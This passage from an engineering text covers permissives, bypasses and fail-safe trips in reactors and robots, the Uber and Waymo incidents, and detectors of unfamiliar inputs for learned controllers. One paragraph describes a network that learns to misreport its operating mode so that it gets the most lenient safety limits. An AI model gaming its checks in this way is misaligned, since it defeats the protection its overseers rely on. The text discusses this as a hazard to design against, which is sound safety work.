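The example reactor needs a trip at 166 °C in start-up and one at 174.5 °C in production, so something has to turn off the lower trip when production begins. If it stayed on, it would keep interrupting good batches, because the thermometer can be off by 2 °C and read 167 °C when a batch is reacting at 165 °C.

Other trips have the same problem. Full cooling should start if the agitator stops during production. But in standby the agitator is off on purpose, and a trip that treated this as an emergency would hold the cooling valve open all week. Operators would soon disable the trip, probably in every mode.

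A trip that can be turned off may be off when it is needed. An operator may turn it off too early or forget to turn it back on, or the control system may misidentify the mode. Engineers therefore have to specify the switching as carefully as the trip itself.

### The permissives of a Westinghouse reactor

Westinghouse's pressurised-water reactors use numbered permissives, such as P-6 and P-10, to control which trips are enabled at each power level. These permissives are a good model because the NRC publishes the reason for each one.

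A nuclear reactor gets its heat from a chain reaction of neutrons, so the number of neutrons reaching a detector indicates the reactor's power. That number grows by many factors of ten between shutdown and full power, which is too wide a range for one kind of detector. The reactor therefore has source-range detectors for the lowest levels, intermediate-range detectors above them, and power-range detectors for the highest levels. Each kind can trip the reactor by dropping the control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction.

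As power rises from start-up (mode 2) to full power (mode 1), the permissives act in this order:

1. **P-6** becomes active when either intermediate-range channel reads about ten times its minimum. The operator may then block the source-range trip by hand, which also removes the high voltage from the source-range detectors. Waiting for P-6 lets the operator confirm that the intermediate range works before giving up the source range.
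2. **P-10** becomes active at about 10% power, when two of the four power-range channels are above that level. The operator may then block the intermediate-range trip and the lower of two power-range trips. The higher one stays on.
3. **P-7**, also at about 10%, automatically turns on six trips that matter only at power, including those for low coolant pressure and for loss of coolant flow in two loops.
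4. **P-8**, at about 48%, automatically turns on a trip for loss of flow in any single loop.
5. **P-9**, at about 50%, makes the reactor trip whenever the turbine trips.

An operator who forgets to block the lower power-range trip at 10% will soon trigger it and shut down the reactor, which is inconvenient but safe.

As power falls, P-9, P-8 and P-7 turn their trips off again because the hazards have gone. When three of the four power-range channels fall below 10%, however, P-10 restores the two trips that the operator blocked. P-6 turns the source-range detectors and their trip back on when both intermediate-range channels fall below the P-6 level.

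| Trip | When it must work | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source range | Mode 2 below P-6; modes 3 to 5 (shutdown) if the rods can move out or are not fully in | Catches a runaway start from almost no power |
| Intermediate range | Mode 2 above P-6; mode 1 below P-10 | Catches a runaway start at higher levels |
| Power range, low | Mode 2; mode 1 below P-10 | Limits a power surge that begins at low power |
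| Power range, high | Modes 1 and 2 | Limits a power surge from any level |
| Loss of flow, two loops | Mode 1 above P-7 | Below P-7, coolant circulates well enough without pumps |
| Loss of flow, one loop | Mode 1 above P-8 | Above P-8, losing one loop could let steam insulate the fuel |
| Turbine trip | Mode 1 above P-9 | Below P-9, the plant can dump the unused steam |

The first row depends on both the mode's name and whether the rods can move. A shut-down reactor does not need the trip if all its rods are in and cannot come out. Including the physical condition is a good way to write any such requirement, because the hazard comes from the rods, whatever the mode is called.

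### What makes the scheme work

An operator can block a start-up trip only after a permissive shows that another trip has taken over. Blocking the trip takes a deliberate action, but it is restored automatically, so a tired crew shutting down at night will still have the source-range trip even if they forget about it.

The voting rule for P-10 is also well chosen. The permissive is on when at least two of the four channels are above the limit and off when at least three are below it, so its state is always clear. One channel stuck high cannot allow a block by itself. It also cannot prevent the trips from returning, because the other three will fall below 10% as usual. Two channels stuck high could do both. NRC's *Reactor Trip System Instrumentation* sets the same rule for the Beaver Valley 1 plant in Pennsylvania.

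P-6 is weaker because it needs only one high channel to become active but two low ones to clear. A single channel stuck high could therefore keep the source-range trip off during a shutdown. The consequences may be limited, because Beaver Valley's accident calculations do not rely on the source-range or intermediate-range trips. The NRC requires these trips at Beaver Valley to make the whole system more reliable.

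The designers chose P-7's voting rule to guard against the opposite danger. P-7 becomes active if either P-10 or the steam pressure in the turbine indicates more than about 10% power, and it clears only when both are low. A pressure sensor stuck high would therefore leave the at-power trips on too long, which might cause a needless shutdown but would not remove any protection.

A block can also turn off more than its name suggests. For example, the intermediate-range detectors stop further rod withdrawal before they trip the reactor, and the NRC warns that blocking the trip also disables this earlier protection. A specification should therefore list everything each block turns off.

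### Keeping the mode signal away from the network

Detectors outside the reactor vessel, not the rod control system, determine whether P-10 is active. A learned controller needs the same separation, so it must not set or report the mode that determines which protections apply to it.

Suppose the example reactor's network could select the mode and misclassified start-up as production. It would send the wrong heating commands, and the same error would raise the trip to 174.5 °C, too high to protect a batch in start-up.

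Training can make this worse. If developers train a network by trial and error and lower its score whenever the protection interrupts production, any output that changes the mode gives the network another way to raise its score. It may learn to report whichever mode has the most lenient limits. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so this can happen without any intention to deceive.

The network can still request a mode change, but the protection system checks the permissives with its own instruments before accepting or refusing. Having the network output its own estimate of the mode is also useful, provided the estimate can only add protection. If the network's estimate is "production" while the level switches show an empty vessel, the recovery function should take over.

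A selector switch on the control panel needs similar treatment, because it shows only what the operator intended. At First Chemical, the operators thought the column was isolated, but steam was still heating it. If the instruments indicate different modes, the system should apply the strictest limits of all the modes that the readings don't rule out.

### The interlocks of the example reactor

The start-up limit of 166 °C is low because the heater can warm the batch by 8 °C a minute. The engineers can allow a higher limit in production by adding a limiter, a relay that disconnects most of the heater's elements so that the batch cannot warm by more than 2 °C a minute. The interlocks are then:

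| Protection | When it may be off | Permissive | What restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip at 174.5 °C | Maintenance only | Vessel empty and feed pipe disconnected | Return of the last maintenance key |
| Trip at 166 °C | Production | Vessel full, agitator turning and limiter active | Loss of any of these conditions |
| Trip on a stopped agitator | Standby and charged standby | Heater disconnected and feed valve closed | Loss of either condition |

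For the second and third rows, an operator must apply the block, but the trip returns automatically. Three separate sensors measure each condition, and two must agree before the system allows a block. The 166 °C trip stays on at low load because small batches warm faster, so operators may have to run them a few degrees cooler.

Restoring a trip automatically can come too late. Suppose the thermometer reads 170 °C in production when the limiter fails and the heater goes to full power. The 166 °C trip returns and acts at once. But the batch may already be at 172 °C, and another 1.5 minutes of warming at 8 °C a minute would take it to 184 °C. The engineers therefore need two limiter relays in series, so that one failure cannot restore full power. They also need a permissive that keeps both relays active until the batch has cooled below 166 °C.

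The nuclear plant avoids this problem with the lower power-range trip. Operators can block that trip only above about 10% power, so its setpoint must be higher than 10%. Otherwise, the reactor would trip before they could block it. When power falls back to 10% and the trip becomes active again, power is already below the setpoint.

Maintenance is an exception to automatic restoration, because opening the cooling valve could injure the person working on it. The protection can safely stay off only if the hazard cannot return, so the engineers require a disconnected feed pipe as well as an empty vessel. Nuclear plants take a similar approach during refuelling (mode 6). Workers disconnect the control rods from the mechanisms that lift them, so operators no longer need a manual trip.

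### When the power fails

The trip breakers of a Westinghouse reactor protect the plant when the power fails. They carry the current to the mechanisms that hold up the control rods, and they work like this:

1. In normal operation, the protection system supplies a steady voltage to a coil in each breaker.
2. To trip the reactor, the system removes that voltage.
3. The coil releases a lever and the breaker opens.
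4. The rod mechanisms lose their current, and gravity pulls the rods into the core.

A cut wire or a failed power supply also removes the voltage, so the reactor trips without any working electronics. Engineers call this de-energise-to-trip. Each breaker also has a second device, the shunt trip, which needs power to open the breaker. Either device can open it alone, so the shunt trip still works if the coil mechanism jams.

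At Beaver Valley, low voltage at the coolant pumps trips the reactor when it is above P-7. Because dropping the rods does not cool the fuel, the low voltage also starts an auxiliary water pump driven by a steam turbine. Short delays keep a brief dip in the supply from shutting down the plant, but after a real loss of voltage the signal must reach the breakers within 0.9 seconds.

The example reactor needs the same mixture. Besides the battery for its monitor and the spring that opens its cooling valve, it needs a heater relay that opens and a feed valve that closes when they lose power. During maintenance, however, the spring is a hazard because software cannot stop it from opening the valve in a power failure, so workers have to put a steel pin through the valve before they start.

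### Machines that fall without power

Removing power is sometimes the most dangerous thing a protection system can do. If a robot arm's motors lose power while it is holding an engine block, the arm may drop the block. Designers can fit spring-applied brakes that lock the joints when the current stops. But a suction gripper may still let go, and locked joints can trap a person, so the arm also needs a gripper that holds without power and a way to release the brakes by hand.

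A robot that balances on two legs has no brake that will keep it upright. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor and it is leaning by 1 degree when the power fails, it will reach 45 degrees in about 1.4 seconds, assuming it falls like a stiff pole. A 70 kg robot would release about 600 joules in falling to the floor, enough to injure someone badly.

The robot's safe state depends on its mode. If it is sitting or hanging from a hoist, cutting the power is fine. If it is standing, a separate recovery function should first make it crouch, using a reserve battery, and a permissive should delay the power cut until sensors confirm that it is down. The recovery function cannot be part of the learned controller, because the controller may be the reason for stopping. Someone whose hand is caught in a joint may not have time to wait for the crouch, so the emergency stop button needs its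 own analysis.

An international standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), was still a committee draft in June 2026, under review by the committee's members. It covers legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay balanced, in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes household robots and those that people ride or wear. A second part will cover how companies use the robots.

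In its published scope, ISO recognises that these robots "could become unstable in the absence of power", but the scope does not yet contain a rule on how they should stop. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the US industry group A3 says the standard has to consider falls caused by a loss of power. She says the target for publication is around May 2028, three years after the project's approval. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard. The German standards body DIN lists a matching European project that began in January 2026.

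### Bypasses

A permissive allows a block because the plant does not need the trip in that mode. A bypass needs stricter rules because it turns off protection that the plant does need, usually so that somebody can test or repair it.

The first thing to specify is how the remaining channels will vote. Take a trip with four channels, any two of which can shut down the plant. If one breaks, staff can bypass it, so that it has no vote, or put it in the tripped state, so that it permanently votes for a shutdown. Suppose each working channel has an independent 1% chance of failing to respond:

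| Fourth channel | Votes needed | Chance that the trip fails |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Any two of four | 4 in a million |
| Bypassed | Two of the other three | 300 in a million |
| Tripped | One of the other three | 1 in a million |

Bypassing the channel makes a failure about 75 times as likely. Putting it in the tripped state gives better protection than having all four channels working, but a single false reading can then shut down the plant.

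The NRC rules for the higher power-range trip follow this logic. Staff have 72 hours to put a broken channel in the tripped state. Losing the channel also removes a quarter of their measurements of how power is spread across the core, so they must either reduce power to 75% or less within 78 hours or check every 12 hours how evenly it is spread. If they don't meet these requirements, they must shut down. They may bypass the broken channel for up to 12 hours while they test the others.

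NRC's *Reactor Core Safety Limits (SLs)* includes general rules for the AP1000, a newer Westinghouse design. Operators should not take protection out of service for convenience. They generally may not enter a mode if broken equipment would force them to leave it, but this rule never prevents a shutdown. A permissive for entering a mode should likewise never block a move to a safer one. If a time limit runs out, or the plant is in a condition that no written action covers, the operators have one hour to prepare and must reach cold shutdown within 37 hours, including that hour. This rule serves the same purpose as the "unlisted" row in the example reactor's mode table.

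For the reactor's three thermometers, the bypass rules could be:

- **Extent:** Only one thermometer may be in bypass at a time.
- **Authorisation:** A supervisor who is not doing the work approves it with a key. The network has no connection to the bypass circuit.
- **Indication:** A light in the control room stays on, and an alarm sounds every ten minutes.
- **Time limit:** After one hour, the bypassed channel automatically goes to the tripped state.
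- **Mode changes:** Nobody may start a batch during a bypass, but shutdown and recovery remain available.

The authorisation rule exists because of accidents like the one at Formosa Plastics, where an operator at the wrong vessel could bypass an interlock by himself. The rule works only if the supervisor inspects the vessel in person.

Designers also have to decide whether a trip should *latch*, meaning that it stays tripped after the reading returns to normal. Without latching, a faulty heater could push the batch to 174.5 °C, trip, cool down and restart all night without anyone noticing. But a manual reset every time would be impractical for a recovery function that takes over for a few minutes several times a day. One compromise is to return control automatically after the first two recoveries in a shift and latch after the third. The valve that drops the batch into cold water should latch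 every time.

The trip should be resettable only when the reading is normal, and resetting it should leave the heater off. A separate command should then start the network's warm-up. Otherwise, an operator who presses "reset" to silence an alarm could turn the heater back on.

### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with an automatic braking system from the factory. Uber's software was driving, with one employee behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates major transport accidents in the United States. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

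| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | The software reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | 44 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
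| 1.2 | 43 | It classified her as a bicycle in the car's path. Steering around her was no longer possible |
| 0.2 | 41 | A warning sounded, and the software planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | The supervisor took the steering wheel |

The car hit her at 39 mph, and the supervisor braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of her past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

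When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this "action suppression" to prevent violent braking for nonexistent hazards. During that second, the software checked the hazard and searched for another path, and the supervisor was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her. After that, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only reduce the impact, the software sounded a warning and slowed the car gently.

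Uber's braking limits added to the problem of the suppressed second. They capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it had to start braking when an obstacle was a little over two seconds away at that speed. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph with the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later.

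Volvo's own system might have prevented the crash, but it was off because Uber's software was driving. The system was active only when a person drove. Volvo and Uber explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors. The system's pedestrian function was also specified for speeds up to 43 mph, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that when braking would have begun.

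The operator of a Westinghouse reactor cannot block a start-up trip until another trip has taken over. Uber's self-driving software could take control of the car only on a mapped route, but no permissive checked that anything had replaced Volvo's braking. The supervisor was meant to brake instead. The self-driving system would have switched off immediately if she had unfastened her seat belt, but no interlock required her to watch the road, even though a camera was filming her.

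Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators, and called long lapses of attention a typical effect of relying on automation. Uber had put two people in each car until the previous autumn.

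After the crash, Uber resolved both of the original obstacles to keeping Volvo's system on while its own software drove. It changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority, and Volvo's system then stayed on. Uber also removed the one-second period in which its software suppressed braking, made the software brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe, and kept each object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

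Uber reported that removing the suppression had not increased false alarms. But it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop at the time, so this is weak evidence about what would have happened at 45 mph.

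## Detecting situations the controller was not trained for

If the example reactor's network commands full heat on an empty vessel in standby, the temperature trips do not activate at first, because the 20 °C reading is 160 °C below the limit.

### Near danger, or outside the evidence

Whether the system is close to harm is one question. Whether the controller is working in conditions for which anyone has evidence is another, and the answers can differ:

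| | Conditions like the training data | Conditions unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Far from the limit | A full batch at 160 °C | An empty vessel at 20 °C |
| Close to the limit | A full batch at 174 °C | A half-full batch at 174 °C |

A trip deals with the bottom row. The top right cell needs protection that responds to unfamiliar conditions before any limit is near.

In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues verified a model of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the sea floor. Their proof assumed that the vehicle's sonar software made only small errors and that the vehicle responded to commands as expected. Murky water or a strong current could break those assumptions. The proof would then no longer apply, though the vehicle would not necessarily collide with anything.

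The assumptions that matter also change with the situation. While the software reports no obstacle, the danger is that it has missed one. Once it reports an obstacle, the error in the measured distance starts to matter, and so does the possibility that nothing is there. (The paper's printed formula swaps missed and false obstacles, though its text has them the right way round.)

### Comparing the training data with the mode list

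A specified mode can be missing from the training data because engineers list modes based on what the plant can do, while the data usually comes from plant records, which mostly cover production. The recorder may also be off while the vessel is idle, and developers may delete the first minutes of each batch as atypical.

The comparison takes five steps:

1. Apply the mode definitions to every training record, and label the record with its mode.
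2. Count the separate runs in each mode.
3. Within each mode, compare the range of each variable in the data with the range that the specification allows.
4. Count the examples of each permitted transition.
5. Investigate the records that fit no intended mode.

Step 2 counts runs rather than readings because readings from the same run resemble each other. An hour of start-up recorded ten times a second gives 36,000 readings but only one example of a start-up. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues faced the same problem in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), with a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Their 6,410 training images showed only 22 runways, so they put all the images of each runway in the same set when they divided the data for training and validation.

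Step 5 can also find many images outside the specified conditions. Dario and colleagues started with 12,212 images that other researchers had generated for the same task. Only 64% were within the landing conditions that Dario and colleagues had specified, and they discarded the rest.

The example reactor has hundreds of recorded runs in production and none in the other eight modes. Step 3 might also reveal a gap within production. For example, if all the records come from winter, when the cooling water was between 6 and 14 °C, the network has never controlled a batch in summer, even though the specification allows water up to 22 °C.

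If a mode has no training data, the engineers can collect or simulate some, or they can keep the network out of that mode. Keeping it out requires just a permissive that lets the network control the reactor only during production, and a conventional program for the other modes. This would prevent full heat in standby without statistical detection. Detectors of unfamiliar conditions would then need to handle only the harder cases within production, such as warm cooling water or a new supplier's ingredients.

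### How the detectors work

**Domain checks** compare measured conditions with the range in the specification. Dario and colleagues accepted an image only if the aircraft was between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, rolled by no more than 10 degrees, and met four similar limits. In service, these values would come from satellite navigation and motion sensors, so a bad image could not corrupt them. For a neural network that uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft, *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) similarly suggests basing the monitor on the weather and time of day, and perhaps leaving out the images and the network's own output.

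Engineers can verify a domain check like any other interlock, but it covers only measured variables. The landing specification required clear daylight, but the dataset had no record of weather or lighting, so the check covered neither.

A monitor can check an input's **distance from the training data** without anyone having to write down an allowed range. Dario and colleagues measured the brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, the variety of pixel values) of every training image. They rejected a new image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images.

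Checking one property at a time misses strange combinations. In the example reactor, a hot batch normally gets little heat, so temperature and heater power move in opposite directions. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For two variables, it is:

**d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)**

Here z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations by which each reading differs from its average, and ρ is the correlation between them. When ρ is −0.9, a temperature 1.5 standard deviations above average and a heater power 1.5 below give a distance of about 1.5, which is ordinary. If both are 1.5 above, the distance is 6.7. Neither reading is unusual alone, but the network's training data include almost no examples of a hot batch on high heat.

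Engineers can also use values inside the network to measure how far a new input is from the training data. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the last layer before the output each time their network correctly detected a runway in the training data. They grouped these values, drew a box around each group, and rejected any new detection whose values fell outside every box.

**Disagreement among models** requires several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks learn similar answers where data is plentiful, but little in the training forces them to agree elsewhere. Five networks might command between 40% and 44% heat for an ordinary batch, and between 5% and 100% for an empty vessel. Agreement is weak evidence of safety, because the networks share the same gaps in their training data and may all be wrong in the same way.

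**Conformal prediction** turns past errors into an alarm threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a separate model predicts the reactor's temperature ten minutes ahead:

1. The engineers set aside 199 production batches that played no part in training.
2. They record the model's largest error in each batch.
3. They sort the 199 errors and take number (199 + 1) × 0.95 = 190, counting from the smallest. Say it is 2.4 °C.
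4. In a new batch, an alarm sounds if the error exceeds 2.4 °C.

The chance of an alarm in a new batch is then at most 5%, however poor the model is, as long as the new batch is *exchangeable* with the other 199. This means that shuffling all 200 would not change their joint probability distribution.

This guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure detection. An alarm that sounded at random in 5% of batches would satisfy it. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about SAFE, a robot failure detector. SAFE's calibration limits false alarms on successful runs, but does not guarantee that it will detect a failure or that intervening will be safe.

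The 5% false alarm rate is also an average across modes. If 96% of batches are production and 4% are low load, a monitor that raises false alarms in 2% of production batches and 77% of low-load batches still averages 5%. The engineers can calibrate each mode separately, but they need at least 19 runs in a mode for a 5% guarantee and 999 for 0.1%.

More fundamentally, a batch in an unfamiliar mode is not exchangeable with production batches, so the guarantee does not hold in the conditions the detector is meant to find.

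### Turning a detector into a requirement

A detector's score protects nothing until somebody specifies what the system must do with it. For production, the requirements could be:

| Detector | Signal | Threshold | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain check | Cooling water temperature | Above 14 °C, or no reading | 1 second | The recovery function takes over |
| Distance | Mahalanobis distance of six readings | Larger than in 99.9% of held-out readings | 10 seconds | The safety filter limits warming to 0.5 °C a minute |
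| Disagreement | Range of five networks' heating commands | 15 percentage points | 10 seconds | The heater follows the lowest command |
| Conformal prediction | Error of the ten-minute forecast | 2.4 °C | 1 minute | An operator gets an alert |

Written out, the first row becomes: "While the reactor is in production, if the cooling water is above 14 °C or its temperature reading is missing, then the protection system shall transfer control to the recovery function within 1 second."

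The responses are milder when the evidence is weaker or arrives later. The forecast error is known only ten minutes after the forecast, and by then a batch warming at 2 °C a minute has gained 20 °C. An alarm based on this error can alert an operator to a change, but it comes too late to protect the batch.

The monitor's deadlines should be based on how long the response takes. Torfah and colleagues call this time the prediction horizon. For the taxiing aircraft, the monitor has to predict a large deviation from the centreline early enough for a person to take over. A small patch of skid marks may disturb the network only briefly, so they recommend checking for skid marks over a fixed period and handing over control when the aircraft is crossing a long stretch of them.

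### What detectors achieved in experiments

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had never seen. They counted a result as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70%, measured as shared area divided by combined area. The usual requirement is 50%, so some of the errors are small misplacements. All figures are shares of the 2,212 images:

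| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Landing conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half the errors but rejected 40.8% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left undetected errors on 12.0% of all images, only 1.5 percentage points more than the monitors left. The monitor inside the network was the most selective, since 38% of its rejections were errors. For the other two, the share was about 22%, barely above the 20.2% expected from random rejection.

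This scoring is a little unfair to the check on landing conditions because it counts a rejection as a mistake whenever the network happened to be right, even if the aircraft was in conditions for which no one had evidence.

The team then added blur, fog, noise or excess brightness to the images. The monitor of image properties rejected practically every noisy image. In thick fog, it caught nearly all the errors but also rejected two-thirds of all images unnecessarily. It did poorly with moderate frosted-glass blur, where the network was wrong on 38.6% of all images and the monitor caught only a small share of those errors (6.0% of all images). The monitor inside the network was nearly useless against the strongest noise, accepting wrong outputs on 76.9% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical systems. They list model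 disagreement and conformal prediction as other options but did not test either.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor designed to give reasons people can read. The monitor learned from 6,127 driving images, which it sorted into ten overlapping ("fuzzy") groups by weather, scene, time of day and image quality. It classed the object detector as unreliable in two groups, one centred on dark images of city streets on clear nights and the other on overcast city streets by day. Salvi and colleagues took 2,626 further images, excluded those with conditions typical of these two groups, and tested the monitor on the remaining 87%. They counted a miss as hazardous if the detector overlooked a car in the region directly ahead.

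| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Hazardous misses accepted | Harmless images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43.1% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 76.9% |
| Fuzzy | 0% | 0.50% | 3.2% |

The fuzzy monitor reduced availability only slightly, but it caught none of the hazardous misses. This contradicts the claim by Salvi and colleagues in their abstract that it increases safety more than other monitors. There were about 11 hazardous misses, or 0.50% of the images, although Salvi and colleagues argue that little danger remained once they had excluded the worst conditions. The neural network caught about 85% of these misses but rejected more than three-quarters of the harmless images. With so few hazardous images, the ranking could easily change on another dataset.

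### Local models with a coverage-gap monitor

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) proposes using several smaller models of the plant's behaviour instead of one large model. Retraining a large model for start-up can make it worse in production and invalidate the evidence already collected there. Each smaller model has a written domain and weights that never change after validation. A "governor" selects or blends the models, and a separate monitor reports when none of them fits.

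The monitor combines the difference between predicted and measured behaviour, the governor's uncertainty about which model to use, and how long the mismatch has lasted. Suppose a batch is warming by 1.5 °C a minute, but the production model predicts 0.4, the low-load model 0.9 and the start-up model 3. If none of the models fits for a minute, the monitor reports a gap. It cannot identify the cause, because a failing thermometer could produce the same readings.

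Spotorno and colleagues keep this monitor separate from conformal prediction because a change of operating conditions can break exchangeability. They also warn against treating its threshold as a certified false-alarm rate. Engineers often have to extrapolate from common errors to very rare ones, for example with this formula for errors R above a high level u:

**P(R > τ | R > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(τ − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)**

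Suppose 1% of the reactor's prediction errors exceed 2 °C, and the engineers want a threshold τ that only one error in a million exceeds. With a scale σ of 0.5 °C and a fitted shape ξ of 0.1, τ is 9.6 °C. If ξ is really 0.2, τ should be 15.3 °C. A modest amount of data may not be enough to tell whether ξ is 0.1 or 0.2.

The proposal suits a plant like the example reactor, whose modes are already few and named. But Spotorno and colleagues report no experiments, and they accept that one fixed model inside a Simplex arrangement may be preferable where a good monitor and recovery function already exist. To justify their use there, local models would have to detect gaps earlier, be easier to revalidate or keep the plant running more of the time. Blending also needs its own safety argument, because the average of two safe actions can be unsafe. For example, averaging a left turn and a right turn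 around an obstacle steers into it.

### False alarms

A detector that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 0.1% of checks under ordinary conditions give a false alarm, that is 36 an hour.

The usual remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, two in a row would have a probability of 0.001², or one in a million, and three in a row one in a billion. But errors usually come in runs. Glare lasts for seconds, so an image that confuses a detector tends to be followed by another that does too. Suppose 0.1% of checks are still false alarms, but each one has a 90% chance of repeating at the next check:

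| Alarms required in a row | If errors are independent | If errors come in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 an hour | 3.6 runs an hour |
| 2 | One every 28 hours | 3.2 an hour |
| 3 | One every 3 years | 2.9 an hour |

The 36 alarms form 3.6 runs because the average run lasts ten checks. Requiring three alarms in a row removes only the shortest runs. To reduce false interventions to one every ten hours, the system would have to wait for 35 alarms in a row before intervening, which takes about 3.5 seconds.

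Waiting for consecutive flags also delays the response to real problems. If the detector flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs, getting three flags in a row takes an average of 3.7 checks, or about 0.4 seconds. If it flags only 20%, it takes an average of 155 checks, or more than 15 seconds. Engineers should therefore use recorded data to measure how long runs of false alarms and missed detections last before choosing how many consecutive flags to require.

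Combining detectors runs into the same problem, because two monitors that use the same image may fail together. Ruchkin and colleagues note that one blurred sonar image can make the software miss an obstacle or report one that isn't there, and can also corrupt its distance estimate.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

In 2026, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes, an ordinary part of driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first incidents. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

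Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated the software in June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one.

Waymo recorded eight more entries into closures between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. On 6 November it narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, but three more cars entered a closure on 9 November. Two days later, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

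Waymo filed a recall on 19 November. The recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. Waymo said that the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

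The public record contains little information about the cause. The first filing states that the cars failed to recognise the zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. Accounts of the autumn incidents mention failures to identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. None of these accounts states whether such closures were missing from the training data.

It is therefore unclear whether a detector of unfamiliar inputs would have helped. If a car recognised the cones but gave something else priority, the scene may have been familiar. If it did not recognise them, a detector would have helped only if the scene looked unusual by the detector's measure. A domain check could stop cars from entering planned closures if someone keeps the list of closures up to date. Waymo's earlier remedy included operational changes of this kind, but they would not cover a lane that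 a patrol car had closed a few minutes earlier.

A second recall involved a failure in a familiar situation. In May, a Waymo car stopped for a police officer directing traffic. When passing vehicles hid the officer, the car drove on and collided with another vehicle. The software had recognised the officer's signal but did not retain it. The missing requirement was to keep obeying the last signal while the officer is out of sight.

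Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Even if that figure is right, it is an average over all driving, so it is weak evidence of how safely the cars handle closed freeway lanes.

### Whether a detector can carry a safety argument

If no simple instrument can check for the hazard, as when a network must find the right runway in an image, the designers may have to rely on a detector for situations outside the network's training or keep the system out of service.

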